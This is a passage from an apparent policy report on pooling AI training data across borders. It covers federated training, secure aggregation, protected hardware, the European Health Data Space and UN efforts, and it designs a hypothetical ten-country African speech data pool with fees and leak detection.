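A pool of flood readings, speech recordings or chest scans would lose almost nothing by excluding defined classes of hazardous data, but a pool of virus data would lose some of its most useful material. Members would also need definitions clear enough for a scientist to apply before starting an experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest defining restricted data by virus family, the characteristics under study and the amount of data. Exclusion works less well for population data. An American contributor could stay below the US threshold by offering 100 genomes, but that is far too few to train most useful models.

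Vetting users lets a pool keep sensitive data, but checking people, projects and results costs money every year. Secure facilities for AI training also need large amounts of computing power, and existing ones have a track record mainly in ordinary health research. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US government to pay for a shared platform that could then charge fees, which poorer members of an international pool might struggle to afford. Even perfect vetting would not satisfy the US rules, because they bar a hospital in Shanghai no matter how carefully it handles data.

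Limiting membership would satisfy those rules, and it is the only one of these measures that addresses the fear of helping a rival's industry. But the pool would lose whatever data the excluded countries would have supplied. A pool of isiXhosa speech would lose little without China and Russia, but a weather pool would lose readings from much of Asia. Leaving China out of a rare-disease pool would exclude roughly one in six of the world's people, and these records are pooled because no country has enough patients.

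## Can countries train on joint data without handing it over?

A hospital that can't send patient records abroad may still be able to help train a model on them. It can train a copy of the model in-house and share only the result. It can also let approved outsiders work on the records inside a secure computing facility, or send encrypted records to a machine whose operator can't read them. None of these methods gets around a ban that also covers trained models, as China's draft export controls would.

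### Federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes federated training designed for mobile phones, which hold text and photos that people may not want to upload. The method, federated averaging, alternates between training at each site, in this case a phone, and merging the results. A coordinator merges them by averaging the sites' parameters, weighting each site by its share of all the records.

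"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" identifies communication as the main constraint. It reports that having each site do more training before reporting back cut the number of rounds of communication by a factor of 10 to 100.

Suppose the three hospitals that want to detect tuberculosis hold different numbers of chest scans. After one round, they return different values for one of the model's parameters.

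| Hospital | Scans | Weight | Value returned | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Norwegian | 3,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Brazilian | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Merged model | 10,000 | 1.0 | | **0.8** |

The Brazilian hospital has the most influence on the merged value. A one-point increase in the value it returned would have raised the merged value by 0.6, compared with only 0.1 for the same increase from the Kenyan hospital.

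This is reasonable if all the scans are alike. But the Kenyan hospital may have an older machine that produces darker images, so that 2.0 is the best value for its patients and 0.8 works badly. More rounds may not help, because the Brazilian scans keep pulling the average back. Longer training between rounds can hurt, since the copies drift further apart before the coordinator merges them. Equal weights would give 1.17, which is better for Kenya but makes less use of the largest collection.

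Each hospital can instead take the merged model and train it a little more on its own patients' records. Researchers tried this in 2025 with the records of more than 26,000 people with multiple sclerosis, to predict whose disability would worsen. The adapted models did better than the shared one.

### Ten drug companies

The first large trial among competitors was MELLODDY, which ten drug companies ran with European Union backing from 2019 to 2022. It had €18 million in funding, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). The companies wanted to predict what a molecule does in the body, such as whether it is toxic. The project's scientific paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that the companies together had 2.6 billion measurements on more than 21 million molecules. Most of the molecules were trade secrets not yet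 patented.

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the companies divided the model. They trained a common part together, which learned general features of molecules. Each company kept a private part that turned those features into predictions for its own laboratory tests, so its rivals never learned what it was testing for.

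Each company then compared the joint model with one it had trained alone. The typical joint model closed 4% of the gap between the company's own model and a perfect one at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% at estimating how active they were. If a company's own model scored 0.70 out of 1 at sorting, the typical joint model would score 0.712. The joint models could also make confident predictions about a roughly 10% wider range of molecules.

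These gains are small, considering that the models trained on ten of the industry's largest collections. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by less each time. Still, all ten companies benefited, with larger gains on tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Computing for the final year cost about $1.2 million, while bringing a drug to market costs €1.9 billion on average, according to the European Commission's research database (CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY*). A small improvement could therefore easily pay for itself.

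The gains were also uneven. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, said in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026). A company with a huge collection already knows much of what the others could teach it. A pool of countries would have the same problem, because the countries with the most important data would have the least reason to join.

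### What the updates reveal

Model updates can reveal the data used to compute them. In MELLODDY's security tests, an attacker who saw one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether that company had trained on a particular molecule. The project therefore used secure aggregation, which hides each update from the coordinator.

The three hospitals could do the same by agreeing on random numbers in pairs. Say the Kenyan and Norwegian hospitals agree on 7, the Kenyan and Brazilian on 4, and the Norwegian and Brazilian on 2. In each pair, the first hospital adds the number to its weighted value and the second subtracts it. The coordinator then receives 11.2, −4.7 and −5.7 instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The numbers look meaningless separately, but they still add up to 0.8.

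The members still see the merged result, and from it a drug company could work out that one of its rivals had used a certain molecule, though not which rival. If a company left halfway through, the others might identify its molecules from what changed, so Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting members join or leave only in groups. In a pool of three countries, a member that attacked the model would know that any data it uncovered came from one of the other two.

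Secure aggregation also protects patients less than it protects companies. If someone can tell that a person's record helped train an HIV model, hiding which hospital the record came from hardly helps that person. Differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record changes the result much, would protect the patient better. MELLODDY rejected it because it reduced the models' accuracy too much.

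Hiding the updates also makes it harder to pay members according to their contributions, because the coordinator can't see whose data helped. Oldenhof and colleagues say that hardly anyone has worked on measuring contributions privately. Members could calculate their own scores, but somebody would have to check that they did it honestly.

### Protein models

Five drug companies have since used federated training on a much newer kind of model. AlphaFold and its successors were trained on the Protein Data Bank, but only about 10,600 of the bank's more than 240,000 structures contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have thousands more such structures in their own archives.

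AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda used 20,167 private structures to fine-tune OpenFold3, an open model from Columbia University similar to AlphaFold 3. Apheris, which sells federated training software, ran the project. Its paper *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports the results, based on 1,056 structures that the companies had kept out of training.

| Measure | Before | After joint training |
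|---|---|---|
| High-quality predictions of how protein and drug fit together | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Drug molecule in the correct position | 28.9% | 46.8% |

This is a large improvement, and it put the model about 10 points ahead of the best public one. But a company could have achieved some of it by fine-tuning OpenFold3 on its own structures. The joint model also beat every model trained on one company's data. That comparison matters more to a company deciding whether to join, but Apheris' summary doesn't include the margin. Apheris also has an obvious interest in the result. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined a second project, with AstraZeneca, and their decision is probably better evidence that the first was worthwhile.

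Federated training may work nearly as well as training on data gathered in one place. Ta, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a molecule-generating model both ways in *Federated Discrete Denoising Diffusion Model for Molecular Generation with OpenFL* and found that the two versions did about equally well.

### Hospitals in several countries

In the best-known medical trial, run during the COVID-19 pandemic, twenty institutions around the world trained a model that used chest X-rays, blood tests and vital signs to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. Its accuracy score was on average 16% higher than those of models trained at a single site. It also performed much better on patients from other hospitals, which matters to a hospital that wants to use a model built elsewhere.

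This gain looks much larger than MELLODDY's, though the two projects measured it differently. A likely reason is that a single hospital had seen relatively few COVID-19 patients, while each drug company started with decades of measurements. Joint training should therefore help more with rare diseases than with common ones.

Newer European projects have spent much of their time on preparation. GenoMed4ALL set out to pool genetic and clinical data on blood diseases across borders, according to CORDIS's *Genomics and Personalized Medicine for all though Artificial Intelligence in Haematological Diseases*. BETTER sends a program from hospital to hospital, adding to the result at each one. Its members had to convert their records to a common format before they could begin final technical tests.

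### Secure research environments

In a secure research environment, such as UK Biobank's platform, users visit the data and should take away only results that staff have checked.

OpenSAFELY, a British system for family doctors' records, is stricter. Researchers write their program using made-up records and submit it. The system runs the program on the real records, which the researchers never see, and publishes a log of what it ran. The African proposal for pathogen databases would similarly send requests to the data and return results.

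AI models are harder to check than ordinary results. Staff can read a table of averages and notice that one row describes a single patient, but nobody can read a billion parameters this way. The data holder can test the model with known attacks before releasing it, or keep it in-house and let users send it questions. Neither option is foolproof, and keeping the model in-house leaves users dependent on the data holder for as long as they need it.

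### The European Health Data Space

The European Union has made secure environments compulsory for much of its health data through its regulation on the European Health Data Space, which came into force in March 2025. The regulation will require hospitals, registries and health companies to make data available for secondary use, meaning purposes other than treating the patient. Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and those for genetic data from March 2031.

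Applicants will ask a national health data access body for a permit. The regulation allows scientific research, including training and testing AI systems for health. It forbids using the data for advertising or for harmful decisions about people, such as refusing them insurance. Users must work in a secure environment and may download only non-personal data. Patients can opt out.

These rules don't settle when a trained model may leave. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if its developer shows that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it is insignificant. A developer could therefore get a permit and train a model, then find that it can't take the model out.

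For users outside the EU to qualify, their country must also either give European applicants access to its own health data on terms no more restrictive than the EU's or join the EU's data network. Countries outside Europe's single market can't join until 2035. This rule is much stricter than the weather regime, where a country that sends no readings still gets the forecasts. It protects European hospitals from giving data away without getting any in return. But it could exclude a Kenyan university whose own hospital would gladly share its records, because Kenya has no comparable system.

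Fees are meant to cover the cost of supplying the data. They don't give hospitals a share of what a company earns from a model.

### Protected hardware

Confidential computing relies on a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it. The hospitals first agree on a training program. The processor starts it in a protected area and signs a statement identifying which program is running. Each hospital checks the signature and only then sends the key that decrypts its scans. The program trains on all 10,000 scans together and releases only the model, so the hospitals avoid the problems of averaging.

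Countries that train on joint data inside secure processors have to trust the company that makes the processor and anyone who can physically reach it. In October 2025, American researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD servers. They used a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between processor and memory, and recovered the secret keys that prove a machine is genuine. Chip makers say they don't design these products to withstand physical attacks. That level of protection may be enough for a bank renting computers from a large cloud company, but when countries pool their data, the host government could seize the machine.

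### Computing at every site

The OpenFold3 project needed 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips for nearly a month, 16 for each company, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Each company sent an update of about 2 gigabytes every few minutes, and all of them had to wait for the slowest. A 24-second delay at one company in each round would add 40 minutes over 100 rounds.

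A language model with a trillion parameters would be far more demanding. At two bytes per parameter, each update would be 2,000 gigabytes. With common training methods, every site would also need about 200 H100 chips just to hold the model and its working data, and many more to train it in a reasonable time. Few hospitals or ministries have anywhere near that many. Sites can send less data by merging their copies of the model less often, but each site still needs the chips.

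Members could instead take a finished open model and train only a small add-on to it, which needs much less equipment. Federated training therefore suits fine-tuning and specialist models better than pre-training a large general model.

### Data that nobody else can see

Partners can't easily check each other's data if they never see it. The OpenFold3 partners agreed on a common format and quality thresholds, but each ran the checks on its own structures. They settled discrepancies by discussion and by comparing how models performed at each site. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* warns that federated training does not remove differences in terminology or in how laboratories design their tests.

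Weighting sites by the size of their datasets makes this worse, because a site that counts its duplicates gains influence over the model. The coordinator can test the model with and without each site, but secure aggregation makes that harder.

Oldenhof and colleagues did not expect sabotage, reasoning that a company that corrupts the joint model also harms its own predictions. This argument is plausible for drug companies that all want to use the model, but weaker for governments, since a government with a good model of its own might be happy to see its rivals' model fail.

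### Who owns the model

Even when participants keep their data at home, the rules on who may use the resulting model vary. In Apheris' network, the companies that take part in a project own the model. In Eli Lilly's TuneLab, smaller companies can use Lilly's models and in return let Lilly train those models on their data. According to Amsen, more than 600 companies applied and about 50 had got in by April 2026.

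Joint training may give outsiders nothing. OpenFold3 came from a university and relied on public archives, but five companies own the version improved with private data. Amsen had reported that the companies' training would improve the public tool for everyone, which doesn't fit the ownership terms that Apheris describes.

Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who worked on MELLODDY, suggests that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish it. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, which is doing this with data on how proteins interact with small molecules. The team behind OpenBind, a similar British-led project, hopes to eventually release half a million structures. Producing new data together avoids arguments over ownership, but it works only for data that can be produced again without a patient's medical history.

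Countries that train a shared model on federated health records would have to agree on who owns it before training starts, because afterwards a member can't take back what the model learned from its patients. If every member gets a copy, the model is only as secure as the least careful member's copy. If one country hosts it for the rest, the others keep their records but depend on that country for access to the model.

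## Which designs for a cross-border training-data pool have been proposed, and would they hold?

Most proposals for pooling training data across borders never reached the stage where participants would argue over who owns the model. In its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a United Nations advisory body wrote that it had heard of many data-sharing proposals but that few had materialised, and then made its own proposal.

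### The UN's framework and working group

The advisory body recommended a "global AI data framework" that would define principles for training data, set standards for recording its provenance and create ways to exchange it. The ways to exchange it might include marketplaces for anonymised data, template agreements for cross-border access, and data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it comes from. As an example, the body suggested pooling disease and weather records from every country to predict how climate change will affect health.

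One proposal was for an agency such as UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, to start the process. UNCITRAL has been working on a narrower project, default rules for points that the two parties to a data contract have not agreed on. UNCITRAL's *The “passive” provision of data* (2026) describes a plan for lighter duties on providers who merely let someone else collect data, such as a farmer whose tractor sends readings to a service company. At a meeting in June 2026, participants discussed a news publisher that lets a software company use its articles to develop an AI model. They had not settled whether this counts as providing data at all. Even when finished, the rules will only help to interpret contracts that people choose to sign.

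In the Global Digital Compact, also from 2024, governments asked for a working group on data governance. The group has 27 government members and 27 from business, universities, civil society and the technical community. Under draft terms from CSTD (2025), the UN science and technology commission that hosts the group, it would produce "detailed proposals" for sharing the benefits of data. Members set that draft aside and took two meetings to agree on their own terms, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. The United States argued that governments should manage data nationally and that the group should stick to sharing information and building skills. The group works by consensus, so a single member can keep a recommendation out of the agreed text, though the chair may describe the disagreement in a note.

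The group had planned to hold its last meeting in April 2026, but it met for the eighth time in November. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* still gives the purpose as preparing a progress report for the General Assembly. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes an early draft: "AI systems depend on data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". Few people would disagree with this, but a speech archive couldn't use it to decide what to put in its contracts.

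Governments in the group had asked for more practical evidence. ODET's *Data Governance for Development* (2026) describes how the UN's digital office responded by introducing them to people who run shared datasets. So far the UN has held meetings and produced drafts but has not created a pool.

### European data spaces and Current AI

The European Union has gone further because it can pass binding laws. Its health data space is one of several "common European data spaces" for sectors such as farming, energy and language. Holders generally keep their own data and offer it under shared technical standards. Outside health, joining is mostly voluntary, and the spaces are at very different stages of development.

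In November 2025 the European Commission's Data Union Strategy promised "data labs" to help companies find, clean and combine data for use on the EU's publicly funded AI computers. It also promised to keep sensitive industrial data from leaking abroad, so the pool is mainly for Europe. In 2024 several EU governments founded the Alliance for Language Technologies to gather language data and build models together. These governments share a court and a common budget, which ten countries from around the world would lack.

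In February 2025, France, several foundations and technology companies launched Current AI, which is a funder rather than a data pool. It began with $400 million in commitments and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. A funder of that size could make openness a condition of its grants, as the Human Genome Project's funders did, but the condition would bind only those who need its money.

### Open text and African speech

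Open corpora have delivered the most data so far, because their makers didn't have to negotiate with anyone. In 2024 the French start-up Pleias released Common Corpus, about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or permissively licensed. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of openly licensed text, mostly in English.

They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile. These models performed about as well as the same-size versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of text without such licensing limits. This shows that a developer can build a decent model without unlicensed articles, although Llama 2 was already two years old.

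Speech in African languages has to be recorded before it can be pooled. African Next Voices, a project in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, collected about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice project recorded almost 4,000 hours in Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda, according to *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024).

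The Malawi Voice Data Commons started from almost nothing and gathered thousands of recordings, often over slow connections. People can now report an emergency by calling a free number from a basic phone, and a locally trained model transcribes the call for the district's responders. ODET warns that such projects tend to depend on grants and are most likely to fail when they move from a pilot to permanent national infrastructure.

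| Programme | Who holds the data | Who may use it | Funding and size | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN data framework | Nobody yet | Not decided | No budget or data of its own | None |
| EU data spaces | Public bodies and companies, which mostly keep their own | Varies by sector; permit holders for health data | EU, national and private money; no single total | EU law for health, mostly contracts elsewhere |
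| Current AI | The projects it funds | Depends on the project | $400 million committed at launch | Grant conditions |
| Common Corpus | Pleias, and anyone with a copy | Anyone, under each document's licence | Private and public support; about 2 trillion tokens | Copyright claims |
| Common Pile | EleutherAI and partners, and anyone with a copy | Anyone, under each document's licence | Research groups; 8 terabytes | Copyright claims |
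| Common Voice in three African languages | Mozilla, and anyone with a copy | Anyone | Mozilla, German aid and volunteers; almost 4,000 hours | Very little |
| African Next Voices | Research groups in three countries | Anyone, under open terms | $2.2 million; about 9,000 hours | Licence terms |

### Commons, open release or national control

Tarkowski and Warso, of the European think tank Open Future, want communities to govern datasets as commons. They worry about what they call the Paradox of Open, in which sharing can either weaken or strengthen powerful companies. In their example, people put photographs of themselves and others online under open licences, and developers used the pictures to train facial recognition.

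Tarkowski and Warso propose six principles for data holders. Holders should share as much as they can while keeping necessary restrictions, document where the data came from, and respect the choices of the people who made it or appear in it. Holders should also get something back from commercial users, maintain the data's quality, and give the community a say through an institution it trusts. How open a dataset should be depends on what it contains, so Tarkowski and Warso accept open release for Wikipedia but prefer access by approval for sensitive collections such as UK Biobank.

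The hardest part of designing a pool is getting something back from those who use its data. Some open licences have a "share-alike" clause, which requires anyone who adapts a work to publish the result on the same terms. Tarkowski and Warso concede that this clause may not cover a model trained on the work. They also argue that a data holder can combine an open licence with an approval step. The holder then knows who the first users are, but if the licence allows copying, any of them can republish the data without requiring approval.

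Their more promising example is Wikimedia Enterprise, which charges large companies for a convenient feed of Wikipedia articles that anyone can read for free. ECMWF similarly sells delivery of its open forecasts. But a company would need to buy a finished speech archive only once, because it doesn't keep changing as Wikipedia and the weather do.

Supporters of plain open release can argue that it needs no committee, lawyer or permanent staff. If a grant runs out and the archive closes, other people still have copies, which matters a lot if ODET is right about what happens to pilots. Open release also helps small developers who could not afford to negotiate. Its weakness is that the provider gives up any claim on a company that later profits from the data.

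Supporters of national control disagree about its purpose. The United States used national control to argue against universal rules. Gurumurthy (2025), who heads the campaign group IT for Change and sits on the UN working group, argues for governing data as a resource so that it contributes to development. This resembles the claim countries made over their plants and microbes in 1992. Unlike a village or university, a government can also tax companies, refuse to buy their products and change the law.

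But national control can keep data from a country's own people. At an ODET consultation in Pretoria, participants complained that South African data scientists could not get basic public datasets such as urban plans. They said officials published documents as PDFs, refused requests for usable formats, and granted access depending on who asked. Since 2000, South African law has forbidden officials to demand a reason for such requests. These accounts come from frustrated users, not a survey, but they are a good reason not to assume that a ministry will share the data it controls.

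National control is also awkward for language data, because a language's speakers live on both sides of borders. ODET reports broad support for letting communities keep control of what they hold in common and for matching the degree of openness to the data. For example, a map could be shared on different terms from a recording of someone's grandmother.

### A ten-country speech pool

Suppose ten countries each contribute 1,000 hours of transcribed speech in under-served languages. At a typical recording quality, the 10,000 hours would take up about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The countries want speech recognition for clinics, schools and phone lines, and some return from companies that use the recordings.

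They could begin by dividing the data into core and recommended, as weather services do. The core would be recordings of adults who agreed to AI training, with checked transcripts and a record of the dialect and the terms of consent. Old radio programmes would only be recommended, because nobody asked the speakers for their consent. Emergency calls would stay out of the pool. The Malawi project already keeps them apart from its training recordings and usually deletes them after use. A technical annex, like the WMO's regulations, could set the audio format and minimum hours.

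The consent form would have to describe commercial training plainly, given what happened when researchers relied on a broad form with the Havasupai. The speaker's signature may not be enough for a traditional story or healing song. Participants in Pretoria said many African communities hold such knowledge collectively, so the community would need to agree as well.

Members should also set one rule per language rather than per country. Fula is spoken across West Africa and beyond, so if each country set its own rule, developers would use the recordings of whichever country gave them away. Critics of the EU's pathogen proposal expect the same to happen with virus samples.

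#### Who may train, and where

Members' universities, public services and small companies could train models on a secure platform, as UK Biobank's users do. The pool would probably have to rent the platform from a cloud company, since Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. Federated training would add little, because the members are willing to send their recordings abroad and few have enough chips at home.

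A leading developer is unlikely to upload its most valuable model to a platform that ten governments control, so the pool would have to let companies that sign a contract download the recordings, or do without leading developers as customers. The contract could allow speech recognition and translation but forbid imitating a particular speaker's voice or trying to identify the speaker.

An independent steward should run the pool. Participants in ODET's consultations proposed a "data fiduciary", a neutral intermediary between data providers and users. GISAID's history shows how much power such a body can gather. The steward should have to decide on applications by a deadline, give reasons for suspending anyone, and allow appeals to people it doesn't appoint.

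Trained models could leave the platform unless someone could extract recordings from them or use them to clone a contributor's voice. This follows the 1995 weather rule on products made from restricted data. The NIH's ban on sharing any model outside its approved users would be safer, but it would stop a clinic from using the software the pool was meant to produce.

#### What users give back

Members and researchers would pay nothing. Commercial users would pay a flat yearly fee when they get access, whether or not the data ends up in a product. The fee would not depend on a narrow event that companies can avoid, as payment under the plant treaty does. A flat fee also avoids the problem of attribution, which is why ODET recommends a closer look at licences that charge some users when they get access.

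Companies would also give the members a working copy of any dedicated speech recognition model they train on the pool, for public services to use without charge. A leading developer would probably refuse to hand over a general model, but it could offer the members free use of it instead. The contract has to mention models explicitly, because GISAID's reference to "derivatives" leaves it unclear whether models are covered.

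The members' governments will buy speech software for hospitals and tax offices, and they could also press companies to sign by buying only from suppliers that have joined the pool. Like James Love's proposed rule for vaccines, this condition would apply at the point of sale. But the members are ten small markets, which might not matter much to a large company.

#### How the steward finds a breach

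GISAID caught a leak by adding marked records to one user's feed, and the speech pool could do something similar. The steward could pick 20 words that have two equally acceptable spellings and, for each company, choose at random which spelling of each word appears in its transcripts. If someone sells an unlicensed model, the steward can play it the 20 words and compare its spellings with each company's list.

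A model that had never used the pool would match a given list on about 10 words. It would match on 18 or more about once in 5,000 times by chance, because only 211 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns come that close:

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

If the steward checks 100 companies' lists, the chance that at least one innocent company matches that well is still only about 2%. A match that close would justify opening an investigation but wouldn't be enough to settle it.

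The test will miss many breaches. A model may not remember spellings that it saw only a few times, and a careful thief would standardise them before training. Two companies could also compare their copies and find the marks. The steward would still need provenance records and the right to inspect a user's training files. Penalties could start with a warning and rise to loss of access to new recordings. Ostrom found similarly graduated penalties in lasting fisheries and irrigation systems. But as GISAID's letters show, nobody can make sure that a former user has deleted every copy.

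#### Who pays for the recordings

African Next Voices' grant works out to about $240 per hour of speech. If that covered most of the cost, 10,000 hours would cost roughly $2.4 million. Donors could pay for this as they pay for weather stations through SOFF, but the money might run short, as it has at SOFF, which has had to postpone support for countries as a result.

The pool also has to pay for staff, storage and new recordings after the first grant ends. If this costs $1 million a year, twenty companies paying $25,000 each would cover half, the share that industry pays for the WHO's flu network. Governments could divide the rest according to national income. The budget should include proper wages for people who transcribe and check recordings, which are the only benefit that doesn't depend on a product succeeding. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data counts such pay as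 benefit-sharing, because these workers often have short contracts and low pay while others get the value of their work.

#### How a member leaves

The agreement should say at the start that a country can stop sending recordings but can't remove past ones from existing models. The steward could issue a numbered version of the pool each year and leave the departing country's recordings out of the next one. Companies would have to use the new version for any model they began training after that. They could keep existing models in service, perhaps for a fixed number of years.

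A departing country would keep the models it had already received. Otherwise members would be afraid to leave, and cautious governments would be afraid to join. Countries could leave only in groups, to hide what each had contributed, as MELLODDY's designers suggested for companies. Individual speakers could withdraw when the next yearly version came out.

### Would the speech pool hold?

Of the five conditions that seemed to help the older regimes, mutual need is the one in doubt here. Recordings of one Bantu language can help a model with another, but they help much less with Quechua. Ten countries with related languages would have more reason to stay in the pool than ten chosen for political balance, and would find it easier to share transcribers and agree on spelling.

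The members do have a common interest in sharing costs. Two members that share a language would also do better by bargaining together, as the two news archives would.

Free alternatives are the bigger threat to the fees. In November 2025 Meta released speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, which anyone can download. Google has paid African universities and other partners to record speech in 21 languages and has published the results. If these free models and data are good enough, companies won't pay much for the pool. The pool could still offer more hours, local dialects and better transcripts, but its members should treat company fees as extra money and not rely on them to keep it open.

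The supply of recordings would probably continue if public funding stayed steady, but the payment terms would hold only while the pool kept adding speech that companies could not get elsewhere. If the members care more about having working software than about being paid, they could release the recordings openly and save the cost of the contracts. This would also require the speakers' consent, and it could not be undone.

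### A general pool for leading models

A pool meant for training the most capable general models would be much harder to hold together. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Adding all 2 trillion tokens of Common Corpus would increase that by less than 6%, and the gain in new material would be smaller because large training sets already contain much of the same text and code, such as Wikipedia and open-source software. A university that has collected nothing would get a complete starting collection from Common Corpus.

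The parties with the least data would be the most eager to join. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have to contribute records that their rivals lack and would get back mostly text they already have. MELLODDY's largest contributors also gained the least, but they could keep their molecules secret from one another.

Governments could try to compel the leading AI developers to contribute data, but most of these developers are in the United States and China, which both already limit the export of some data on security grounds. Other countries could pool the holdings of their public broadcasters, libraries and archives, but they would then need the computers to train models on them. According to the United Nations, none of the world's 100 largest high-performance computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country in 2024. One company in the global South had spent $70 million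 renting chips for a single three-month training run. The UN advisory body's proposal for a global AI fund was limited to small and medium-sized models.

Small developers, universities and governments without a large AI industry would probably join such a pool. Leading developers would use whatever it published and might sponsor it, but would not contribute their own best data. The pool would work much like Common Corpus with more members. That could be worth having, but a treaty would have little to enforce.

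The same companies have more reason to buy access to the speech pool. A yearly fee of $25,000 is far less than they would spend recording 10,000 hours themselves, and under the contract they would not have to hand over their users' conversations.
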